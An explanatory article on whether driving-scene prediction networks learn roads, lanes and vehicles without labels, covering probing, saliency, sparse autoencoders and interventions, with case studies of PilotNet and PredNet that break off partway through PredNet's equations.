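# What driving-scene prediction networks learn about roads, lanes and vehicles without segmentation labels

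## What it means to learn segmentation from prediction alone

A driving-scene prediction network is a neural network that uses recent recordings from a car's sensors to predict what those sensors will record next. The sensors are mostly cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Universities and car companies build these networks because a car has to anticipate traffic to plan, and because recordings of driving are easy to get. A person can easily divide the recordings into road, lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, but the recordings don't come with these divisions marked. Since about 2016, researchers have asked whether the networks develop such divisions internally, and the answer depends a good deal on what "develop" means.

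### Networks, losses and layers

*3D and 4D World Modeling* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a function that takes observations from the past few time steps, often together with the car's planned actions, and outputs a predicted scene for the next few. An observation is whatever a sensor records at one moment. A camera frame is a grid of colour values, a lidar sweep is a list of points in space, and an occupancy grid marks each small block of space as filled or empty. Many authors call a network that does this a world model, especially when it uses the car's actions as input, though Kong and colleagues complain that the field uses the term inconsistently.

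The network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its representation of that input. Engineers choose the network's input and the output it should produce, but nobody prescribes what the numbers in the intermediate layers stand for.

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how far its output is from the target. For camera frames, a common choice is the squared difference in brightness, averaged over all pixels. For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. Training calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it,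 and repeats this a very large number of times.

In labelled training, people produce the target. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) had annotators outline everything visible in 5,000 street images, which took more than an hour and a half per image, or more than 7,500 hours in total. A prediction network needs no annotation because its target is the next stretch of the recording. *DriveLaW* (2025) justifies taking driving features from the middle of a video generator on the grounds that real driving supplies almost unlimited video, while dense annotation is expensive.

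### What counts as a segment

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or car. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, so two cars side by side count as two. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) combines the tasks by assigning each pixel a class number and an object number. It distinguishes countable "things" from "stuff", such as sky, grass and road, which has no individual members. The object number is irrelevant for stuff, and all road pixels in an image form one segment. Whoever builds the dataset decides which classes are things and which are stuff.

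A road agent is anything that can move through traffic on its own, such as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. To separate road agents, a network must assign each pixel both a class and an instance, because with classes alone a row of parked cars can merge into a single region. It must also recognise that parked cars belong to the same class as moving ones.

A lane is harder to learn because it may look exactly like the strip of asphalt next to it and differ only in lying on the other side of a painted line. The Cityscapes class "road" includes lane markings and extends across them, so no Cityscapes score is evidence about lanes. Lanes are also partly a matter of convention, and no network could learn two conflicting conventions from raw video. According to *ElasticLaneNet* (2023), one lane dataset treats a crossroad where cars may turn left or go straight on as two lanes with four lines, while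 another treats it as having no lanes.

What counts as one stretch of road, such as the piece between two junctions, depends on what connects to what. The class-and-object format cannot represent these stretches as long as road is treated as "stuff", a class that isn't divided into individual objects, and pixel scores hardly measure connection. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), which works with satellite images, points out that a road broken into fragments can still score well pixel by pixel. A gap a few pixels wide barely lowers the overlap score, even though it cuts the route in two.

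Road is also easy to label because the camera sits behind the windscreen, so the road is nearly always at the bottom of the picture. Cordts and colleagues tested a predictor that ignores the image and gives each pixel position the label most common there in the training set. Its intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) was 80% on road, 23% on cars and 0% on people. A high road score alone is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise road.

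### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a prediction network "has learned to segment" may mean that the segments can be read from its representation with the help of a few labels. The usual test is to freeze the network's weights and train a small classifier, the simplest being a linear probe, on its representation of some labelled images. If the classifier works on new images, the representation contains the information in an accessible form. But this test uses labels, which fit the classifier to the division the researcher chose. People can annotate raw images, so the pixels already contain the information, and the useful measure is how much more accessible the network makes it.

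A stronger claim is that the network's representations group pixels into segments without any labels. The pixels of one car would have similar representations that differ from those of the next car, and a simple clustering method would find each car's outline. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) is an example from outside driving. Its network, trained on internet video, predicts which regions of a still image would probably move together, and these regions are its segments. The paper excludes streets and walls because it counts them as non-movable, so even if this approach worked perfectly for vehicles, it would not segment roads or lanes.

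The third claim is that the network relies on the segments, meaning that later layers use them to compute the output. Observation alone cannot establish this, so a researcher has to intervene by changing the representation while the network runs. For example, they could shift the numbers that represent a car towards those typical of a pedestrian and check whether the predicted motion slows down. Such evidence is scarce. *A Latent-Centric Perspective on World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, Dong and Shao, 2026) lists limited causal interpretability as one of five recurring bottlenecks in the field.

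None of these claims implies the others. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and a network can depend on a distinction that a linear probe cannot recover. The network can also group pixels in ways no annotator would. For example, a car and its shadow move together, so grouping by motion is likely to put them in one segment.

### Why prediction should favour segmentation

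In a simple example, a street is seen from above as a grid of cells with a blob on it. Half of all blobs are cars, which advance five cells in the next time step, and half are pedestrians, which advance one. A network can tell them apart by shape. A predictor that doesn't distinguish them can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 1/2, so its loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit per blob. A predictor that does distinguish them gives the right outcome a probability of 1, so its loss is −log₂(1) = 0. Learning the distinction therefore reduces the loss by one bit per blob, even though the training data has no labels for cars and pedestrians.

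Under squared error, if the blob fills one cell with brightness 1, the undiscriminating predictor does best by predicting half brightness in both possible cells, for a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. *Latent-Foresight* (Karypidis, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2026) describes the same averaging in real networks that predict only a single future.

However, if the network in this example receives two past frames instead of one, it can measure how far the blob has just moved and extend that motion without using categories. Knowing that something is a car then helps only where recent motion doesn't determine what happens next, for instance when a car and a pedestrian are both standing at a kerb. The category that improves prediction is also defined by behaviour, so anything that advances five cells counts as a "car", including a fast cyclist.

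The argument can be stated more generally in terms of belief states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole past. For the blob, it would be the current odds of car against pedestrian. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks form such summaries. They generated sequences of symbols from a small machine with three hidden states and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol. They could calculate the correct odds over the hidden states after every sequence. These odds form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map fitted by regression from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer reproduced it. The pattern collapsed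 to a point when they shuffled which odds went with which input, so it was not just an artifact of the regression.

In a harder case, many belief states gave the same prediction for the next symbol and differed only in their predictions for later symbols. The layers taken together contained all the distinctions between these states, but the last layer alone did not. Distances between the states' representations across all layers closely tracked distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and tracked distances between next-symbol predictions much less (R² = 0.31). Looking for such structure only in the layer nearest the output could therefore miss some of it.

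This is good evidence that prediction can produce hidden categories, but it comes from machines with only a few states and does not guarantee that prediction will always do so. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some data, a next-symbol predictor can have a final representation that is not a belief state.

For video, geometry provides a more specific argument. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that when a camera moves through a rigid scene, each pixel's shift depends on its position in the image, its distance from the camera, and the camera's motion. Neighbouring pixels therefore shift by nearly the same amount unless the depth jumps between them or one belongs to something moving by itself. Both tend to happen at the edges of objects, so a network that places every pixel correctly in the next frame must somehow account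 for those edges. Li and colleagues train an image network on masks made by clustering measured motion, rather than on prediction, which shows how much object structure motion carries without human annotation.

The idea also applies to still images. *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction* (2022) infers boundaries from where one part of an image stops being predictable from its neighbours, and these boundaries agree well with contours that people drew. For driving video, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) had already argued in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* that a network implicitly learns object and scene structure through prediction.

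### Why a good predictor may still neglect lanes

Suppose a lane line covers 1% of the pixels in a frame and the network predicts plain asphalt in its place. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the line is 0.2 brighter than the asphalt, the squared error on those pixels is 0.04, which raises the mean loss over the frame by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. If roadside trees fill a fifth of the frame, lowering their error from 0.012 to 0.010 would reduce the mean loss by the same amount, because the loss does not weight pixels by their importance to a driver.

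Lane pixels make up a small share of an image, so people who train lane detectors with labels give them more weight in the loss. *Agnostic Lane Detection* (2019), for example, multiplies the loss on background pixels by 0.4. This correction requires labels that identify the lane pixels, which are not available when a network is trained on prediction alone.

Motion cannot separate a lane line from the road either, although it can separate a car from the background. The geometric argument requires a jump in depth or an object that moves independently, and lane paint provides neither. The paint lies flat on the road at the same depth as the asphalt around it, so both shift together in every frame.

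*World Models* (2018) gives a small example of a network neglecting important details. It trained a network without labels to compress frames from two video games. The network reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on the walls of a shooting game but failed to reproduce the road tiles that mattered in a racing game.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that training networks to reconstruct images systematically favors features that are less useful for perception. They split small photographs into components by how much of the pixel variation each explains. A classifier given only the strongest components, which together explain 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy. Given only the weakest components, which together explain 20%, it reached 55%. Networks trained to reconstruct images learn the strong components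 first and the more useful weak ones last. Networks with equal reconstruction error can also differ widely in how useful their features are. In one comparison, their classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

These experiments used still images that were given to the network, and predicting a future frame is harder. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that hiding parts of the input can reduce the mismatch, and a future frame is hidden in much the same sense. The result therefore applies only partly to driving video.

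The arguments for and against are largely compatible. An ideal predictor would gain from segmenting the scene, but some of the gains are small and come late in training. A large enough network, trained for long enough, will eventually capture even a gain of 0.0004. Lanes also help indirectly, because other cars keep to them. This hardly matters over a tenth of a second, but a network that must predict where a car will be in three seconds does better if it takes the lane into account. If these arguments are right, networks should learn to separate moving road agents early and lanes late, if at all. Lanes have the best chance in networks that predict movement far ahead.

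### What the network has to predict

All of this assumes that the target is a future observation, such as the next frame or lidar sweep. This is the cleanest case because any categories the network learns cannot have come from the target. The 0.0004 problem is also most severe in this case, at least for cameras.

Many recent systems instead predict features, the representation that another network would produce for the future frame. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) does this with DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures. In a comparison by Karypidis and colleagues on Cityscapes, near-future segmentation reached 64.9 mIoU (the overlap score averaged over classes) with a model that generates future pixels and 73.3 with their own model, which predicts DINOv2 features. An oracle reached 77.1. But DINOv2 already had much of the category structure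 before the predictor was trained on any driving video, so a good score shows that prediction preserved the categories, but not whether it would have created them.

Some groups train the feature network and the predictor together. This adds the risk of collapse, in which the feature network maps every frame to the same constant, so the prediction is always correct but the features carry no information about the scene. Karypidis and colleagues train a compressor on top of DINOv2 jointly with their predictor, and prevent collapse partly by requiring that the original features be recoverable from the compressed ones.

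Training a network to predict features can also introduce segmentation labels indirectly. *DeepSight* (2026) predicts features of future top-down views, which can be either rendered images or segmentation maps. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) includes segmentation masks among its training videos, so it learns to produce masks through ordinary supervision. Using segmentation maps as prediction targets is an older practice, and it can improve results. *Predicting Deeper into the Future of Semantic Segmentation* (Luc, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) found that predicting future segmentation maps directly worked substantially better than predicting frames and then segmenting them.

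The remaining target is what the human driver did next, given as either the steering angle or the path the car took. Networks that map sensor input directly to such an output are called end-to-end planners, and they overlap with world models. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) describes one system that starts as a video predictor and then learns to output the car's path, and another that learns to predict future features as part of learning to drive.

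Lane lines matter much more when the network predicts the steering angle instead of the next frame. A line that covers 1% of the pixels may almost entirely determine the correct angle, while the trees are irrelevant. Other vehicles matter mainly when the driver reacts to them, so a car in the oncoming lane may have little effect on what the network learns, even though it is easy for a frame predictor to predict. This training data has no segment labels either, but the driver was looking at the lane while steering, so the recorded angle reflects some of what the driver saw.

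## How researchers read the hidden layers of a network

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out whether an intermediate layer separates cars from road. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). According to Hewitt and Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), two groups studying language networks developed it independently, also in 2016. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe should measure a network at many places without affecting it.

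### The linear probe

In *Orbis 2*, Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) used such a probe on a driving world model. They froze the network's weights, fed in labelled street images from Cityscapes and took the representation from one layer near the end. This representation is a grid with one feature vector (a list of numbers) for each patch of the image. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 512 × 288 pixels gives 32 × 18 = 576 vectors. A single weight matrix turns each vector into 19 scores, one per class, and interpolation enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the labelled image. They trained only this matrix and tested it on images not used for training.

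In this test, Mittal and colleagues replace the earlier frames with copies of one still image, so the score doesn't measure anything the network computes from movement.

For one patch, the probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the feature vector, W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

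Suppose h = (2, 1), the constants are zero, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for road, (0, 1) for car and (−1, 1) for sky. The scores are 2, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so the probe labels the patch as road. If the annotators marked it as car, the loss is −ln(0.259) ≈ 1.35. Training then raises the weights in the car row and lowers those in the other two. It repeats this over many patches until one W fits them all as well as possible.

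The probe is deliberately weak. It applies the same matrix to every patch without using neighbouring patches, so it cannot trace an outline by itself. With vectors of 768 numbers and 19 classes, it has only 14,611 adjustable numbers. If it can still separate cars from road, the network's vectors already largely distinguish the two.

### Measuring overlap

The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

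IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that correctly received the class, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but didn't. Cordts and colleagues add up these counts over the whole test set before dividing. The mean over all classes is mIoU.

For example, a test image might have 100 pixels, of which 70 are road, 20 car and 10 person. The probe labels 68 road pixels correctly and the other 2 as car. It labels 16 car pixels correctly and 4 as road, and it labels 4 person pixels correctly and 6 as road. The IoU is 68/(68 + 10 + 2) = 0.85 for road, 16/(16 + 2 + 4) ≈ 0.73 for car and 4/(4 + 0 + 6) = 0.40 for person. The mIoU, the mean of these three values, is 0.66, although 88% of the pixels are correct. mIoU gives a rare class as much weight as road, but large nearby objects contribute most of the pixels within a class, so a probe that misses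 every distant pedestrian may score only slightly lower.

The practical range of these scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. The guess that ignores the image does well on road, but its mIoU across all classes is about 10%. Coarse patches also limit how high a score can go. When Cordts and colleagues replaced the correct labels with a majority vote in blocks, the result scored 84.6% with blocks 16 pixels wide and 63.8% with blocks 64 pixels wide. Cityscapes images are 2,048 pixels wide, so after they are shrunk to 512 pixels, a patch 16 pixels wide covers 64 pixels of the original width. Interpolating between patches recovers some of the detail, but 60% is still a high mIoU for such a coarse grid.

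### Why a good score can mislead

A probe has its own weights, so it may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. If a layer preserves everything in its input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang therefore compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. In the main experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of English words from the representations of ELMo, a language network. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No grammatical rule predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity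 is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task provide little evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy.

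Position in a street image could play a role similar to that of vocabulary in text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes language models, assigns one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning steps. This detects probes that recognise only where in the chain a representation comes from. A researcher could likewise assign a random class to each patch position in a street image. If the probe learned these labels easily, its road score would be suspect, because a probe can find most of the road from position alone.

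Control tasks can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe. The labels depend on the word's identity, which the representation contains, so accuracy on the control task partly reflects the representation too. Low selectivity is still a good warning sign that a probe is oversized.

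Another control keeps the probe and the labels but replaces the trained network with one that has the same design but random weights. This baseline can be surprisingly strong. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A random layer mixes the input in many ways, and a weighted sum of enough mixtures can approximate almost any smooth property of the image. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, derive this from the established theory of random features.

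The researchers also ran this test on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, using cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variation in the positions of all six with the trained network and 33% with random weights. But tuning the probes' penalty on large weights doubled the random network's score to 66%. The random network did worst on the animals, which are small, so the comparison with random weights may matter more for road than for pedestrians.

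Kutluozen and colleagues suggest two further tests. The first reverses the probe and predicts the features from the positions. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the trained network's features and 2% in the random network's. The second trains a probe on scenes drawn in one style and tests it on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. For driving, the equivalent would be training the probe on daytime images and testing it on nighttime images. A low score on the reversed probe doesn't prove that a distinction is unimportant because, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, the test undervalues anything encoded in directions with little variance, which could easily include lane markings.

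Researchers can also train the probe directly on the raw input. If colour alone identifies sky and trees, a high score on those classes doesn't show that the network learned to recognise them. Many world models also have a tokenizer, an encoder that compresses each frame for the predictor, and this needs its own probe. Mittal and colleagues trained their tokenizer to reproduce DINOv2 features, and it reached 57.19 mIoU by itself, against 58.29 for the predictor. At most 1.1 points can therefore be attributed to prediction.

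*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error made by a control probe trained on shuffled targets, so a score of 100% means the representation did not help the probe.

A network may encode information in a form that a probe cannot detect, so low probe accuracy does not show that the information is absent (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

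### Comparing layers

A layer cannot recover information about an image that the previous layer lost. Probe error can still fall with depth, because later layers may make the remaining information easier to read. In ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, Alain and Bengio measured a probe error of 99% on the input, 87% after the fourth block and 31% after the last, and the error fell at nearly every step.

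That network's training pushed its last layer to separate exactly the classes that the probe tested. A prediction network isn't trained to separate those classes, and its last layers have to produce a future frame or its features, so the classes may be easiest to read from a middle layer. Choosing the best layer by its score on the test images would exaggerate the result, so researchers should use separate images to choose it.

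Differences between layers are also easy to misread. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which raises the probe's accuracy even if that layer doesn't represent grammar better.

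### Clusters and colours

Clustering groups similar feature vectors without using labels. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A researcher can then check whether any group covers the cars, and may use labels to grade the groups once they have formed.

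Researchers still choose the number of groups, and six groups cannot match 19 classes. *vividRGB* (2026) uses six for photographs from several domains. It first reduces each DINOv3 vector from 768 numbers to 16 by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. *vividRGB* doesn't add image coordinates to the vectors, but a network's features may encode position anyway, so a group that covers the lower part of every image may reflect position more than road.

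Many papers also use principal components to make colourful feature maps. The researcher calculates each patch's values on the first three components and displays them as red, green and blue. Patches with similar values get similar colours, so a car may stand out as green against purple asphalt. The choice of colours is arbitrary. *DINOv3* (2025) describes trying all 48 combinations of signs and colour assignments and showing the most visually compelling one. Three components also leave out most of a 768-number vector, so a lane line that is invisible in the picture may still be present in the features. These maps are useful for forming a hypothesis, but testing it requires a score on many images.

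### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced an output. The basic version calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 changes the predicted steering angle by 0.2 degrees, the gradient for that pixel is about 20 degrees per unit of brightness. The map displays this value for every pixel in the image.

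A probe tests what researchers can read from an intermediate layer, whereas a saliency map links the input to the output without showing what happens in between. Saliency maps need no segmentation labels, but they cannot show that a network has a category such as "vehicle". If a map highlights the bottom edge of a car, the network could be recognising vehicles, or it could equally be reacting to any dark horizontal edge on asphalt. The method suits networks with a single output, such as a steering angle. A network that outputs a whole frame has a separate map for each output pixel, so researchers have to choose which to show.

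Barez and colleagues also note that different methods can produce substantially different saliency maps for the same output, and that some methods are insensitive to the network's weights, so their maps may mostly reflect the image. A convincing saliency map is therefore weak evidence until researchers have repeated the procedure on a network with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to search a layer without labels is to look for a single neuron, one of the layer's numbers, that responds to cars, but this often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons.

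Two neurons, for instance, can represent three features, such as buses, traffic lights and lane arrows, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three features affect the first neuron, so it has no single meaning, but they remain distinguishable if they rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is a hypothesis, and that neurons can mix meanings even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

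A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns a representation h into a longer code z, and its decoder rebuilds h from the code:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_out is one direction, and z gives the amount of each direction in h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z times a constant λ, and it discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once.

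In the example with two neurons, suppose h = (−0.5, 0.87), the traffic-light direction. The code (0, 1, 0) rebuilds it exactly, but so does (1, 2, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first code and 4λ for the second, so training tends to produce the code with one active feature. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns at 1. Otherwise training could lengthen the columns and shrink the code, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

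The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. One variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code.

To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This method can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, such as wet asphalt or the rear lights of braking cars. But people choose which features to show and what to call them. Barez and colleagues also report that training can produce duplicate features or let a specific feature absorb a general one. Many features may also have no effect on the network's output.

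### Interventions

Probes, clustering and sparse autoencoders all work on a copy of the representation, and some of the information they find may be left over from earlier processing. Only an intervention can test whether later layers use that information.

Amnesic probing removes what a probe has found. If w is the direction that distinguishes two classes, the altered representation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

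In the earlier example, subtracting the road row from the car row gives w = (−1, 1). For h = (2, 1), h·w = −1 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h̃ = (1.5, 1.5). The road and car scores are now both 1.5, so this probe can no longer distinguish road from car. If the network's predictions for cars get worse, it probably used the removed information. Unchanged predictions are harder to interpret because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

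Steering adds a direction instead of removing it: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = w and α = 1, the same patch becomes (1, 2), which the probe labels as car. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to test whether a language model encoded relations such as "above" and "left", then steered it along the directions for those relations and checked whether its answers named the intended one. In activation patching, a related method, the researcher copies the relevant part of one input's representation into the network while it processes another input.

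An intervention can also change the output for the wrong reason. The direction for "car" may overlap with those for brightness or distance, and a large change can produce a representation that never occurs in normal driving. The researcher should therefore predict a specific effect, such as a vehicle moving more slowly in the next frames, and compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

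| Method | Segments can be read with a few labels | Representations form segments without labels | The network relies on the segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, if it clearly beats the controls | No | No |
| Clustering and principal components | Indirectly, if groups match classes | Yes, if the match holds across many images | No |
| Saliency map | No | No | Shows reliance on pixels, not on categories |
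| Sparse autoencoder | Indirectly, if a feature matches a class | Partly, since people select and name the features | No, unless an intervention follows |
| Intervention | No | No | Yes, if the output changes as predicted and random changes have less effect |

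## Two early networks trained on car-camera video: PilotNet and PredNet

In 2016, researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and at Harvard each trained a network on video from car-mounted cameras. Both groups concluded that their network had learned something about the structure of the scene without labels. NVIDIA's PilotNet was trained to output one number per image, the driver's steering command. Harvard's PredNet was trained to output the whole next frame, which is 61,440 numbers at 128 × 160 pixels in three colours. The Harvard group then used steering as a test, by reading the steering angle from PredNet's representation.

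### PilotNet and the steering wheel

PilotNet takes a single camera image and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius is infinite on a straight road, but 1/r is zero there and changes smoothly between left and right turns. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. A fixed layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers slide small filters across it, and three fully connected layers combine the results into the steering command.

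By late March 2016 the group had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in all kinds of weather. Training minimised the squared difference between the network's output and the driver's command.

Steering was PilotNet's only training target, but the training data also included other human input. The recordings included notes on what the driver was doing, and the group kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane. They also added images warped to look as if the car had drifted or turned off course, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. These choices made lane keeping part of the task, although nobody marked where the lanes were.

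The car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, not counting lane changes and turns. The group also claimed that the network had learned to detect road outlines. As evidence, they showed activations from the first two convolutional layers for two images. The activations for an unpaved road clearly traced its edges, while those for a forest were mostly noise.

This is weak evidence that the network learned to recognize roads. Each unit in the second layer receives input from a patch only 13 pixels wide, which is too small to tell a road from any other pale strip. An unpaved road has long, clean edges that a forest lacks, so ordinary edge filters could produce the same contrast. The group didn't show how an untrained network responds to the two images.

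### Which parts of the image steer the car

A year later, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of an image that most influence PilotNet's steering. They computed a saliency map from activations instead of gradients. They first averaged the activations in each convolutional layer over all its filters, which left one map per layer. They then enlarged the deepest map to the size of the map one layer closer to the input and multiplied the two cell by cell. They repeated these steps with the product and the next map until the result was the size of the input image.

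For example, suppose the deepest map has two cells with values (0, 2) and the next has four cells with values (5, 1, 1, 4). Enlarging the deepest map gives (0, 0, 2, 2), and multiplying the two maps cell by cell gives (0, 0, 2, 8). Rescaling to a maximum of 1 gives (0, 0, 0.25, 1). The first cell had the strongest response in the shallower layer, but its final value is 0 because the deeper layer did not respond there.

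In one street scene, the map highlighted solid and dashed lane lines and the bottom edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without markings it highlighted parked cars, and in another image it highlighted roadside grass. The group also reports that it highlighted bushes along the road and a partly hidden construction vehicle. To their knowledge, no vehicle of that kind appeared in the training data.

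Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, had worked out what such a map measures. They define the contribution of a pixel X to the last convolutional layer as

contribution(X) = γ(X) Σ_P Π_e [a_e w_e / (a_e + b_e)]

and prove that the map computes

map(X) = c γ(X) Σ_P Π_e a_e

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value and c is a constant. The sum runs over all paths P from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product runs over the connections e on each path. Each connection e has weight w_e and leads to a neuron with activation a_e and bias b_e. The map leaves out the weights. The paper argues that this makes little difference when the filters are small, but a region that suppresses a neuron can then count as much as one that excites it.

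More seriously, both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, so replacing PilotNet's three fully connected layers with random ones would make the steering useless but leave the map unchanged. *VisualBackProp* does show that the map depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. The group trained similar networks on 190,000 frames of public driving video and computed maps of the same image at six points during training. The lane markings gradually appeared in the maps. In another image, however, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. These are individual examples, and the paper notes that there is no standard measure of a map's quality.

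The 2017 study therefore tested separately whether the highlighted regions affect steering. Bojarski and colleagues selected all pixels where the map exceeded a threshold, widened these regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. They then shifted only the rest of the image, and finally the whole image. For each shift, they took the median change in the network's output over 200 images. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

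This is good evidence that PilotNet steers mainly by what lies in or near the highlighted regions. The widened regions include much of what surrounds a lane line or a car, so the evidence would be stronger if the group had also shifted other regions of the same size.

Like saliency maps in general, the test can't show that the network has separate categories for lanes and vehicles. A lane line, the bottom edge of a parked car and a strip of grass all mark how far the car can safely move to one side, and they require similar steering. A single internal feature for the boundary of the free road could produce these maps. Filters for steep edges low in the image might also produce them, and would also explain why the map skips the crosswalk line and highlights an unfamiliar construction vehicle.

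### Steering by the wrong cues

NVIDIA's group later found that a network trained on human driving can steer by cues that nobody intended it to use. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that warps recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. The warping treats the world as flat, so it distorts lampposts and other upright objects. The group used the same kind of warping to make the off-centre training images.

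In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet scored increasingly well in the simulator, but their driving on real roads became less stable. The group found a clue when networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in simulation. The human driver had changed lanes in the recordings, and the networks were following the driver's path because it had the least distortion.

To measure the effect, the group recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by distortions will drift towards whichever edge the driver kept to. Networks trained on human-driven paths often copied more than 50% of the driver's offset. Training on lane centres marked by people reduced this to below 5%.

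The 2016 network also trained on warped images, but it drove on real roads, where camera images have no such distortions, so it must have learned some real road cues. The later PilotNet no longer learns without labels, because people marked the lane centres it trained on, and it outputs lane boundaries directly.

### PredNet and the next frame

Lotter and colleagues based PredNet on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience which holds that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on only the errors. Each layer l has four groups of units: a target A_l, a prediction Â_l, an error E_l and a representation R_l. In the lowest layer the target is the camera frame itself. The other quantities are

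Â_l = ReLU(conv(R_l))

E_l = [ReLU(A_l − Â_l), ReLU(Â_l − A_l)]

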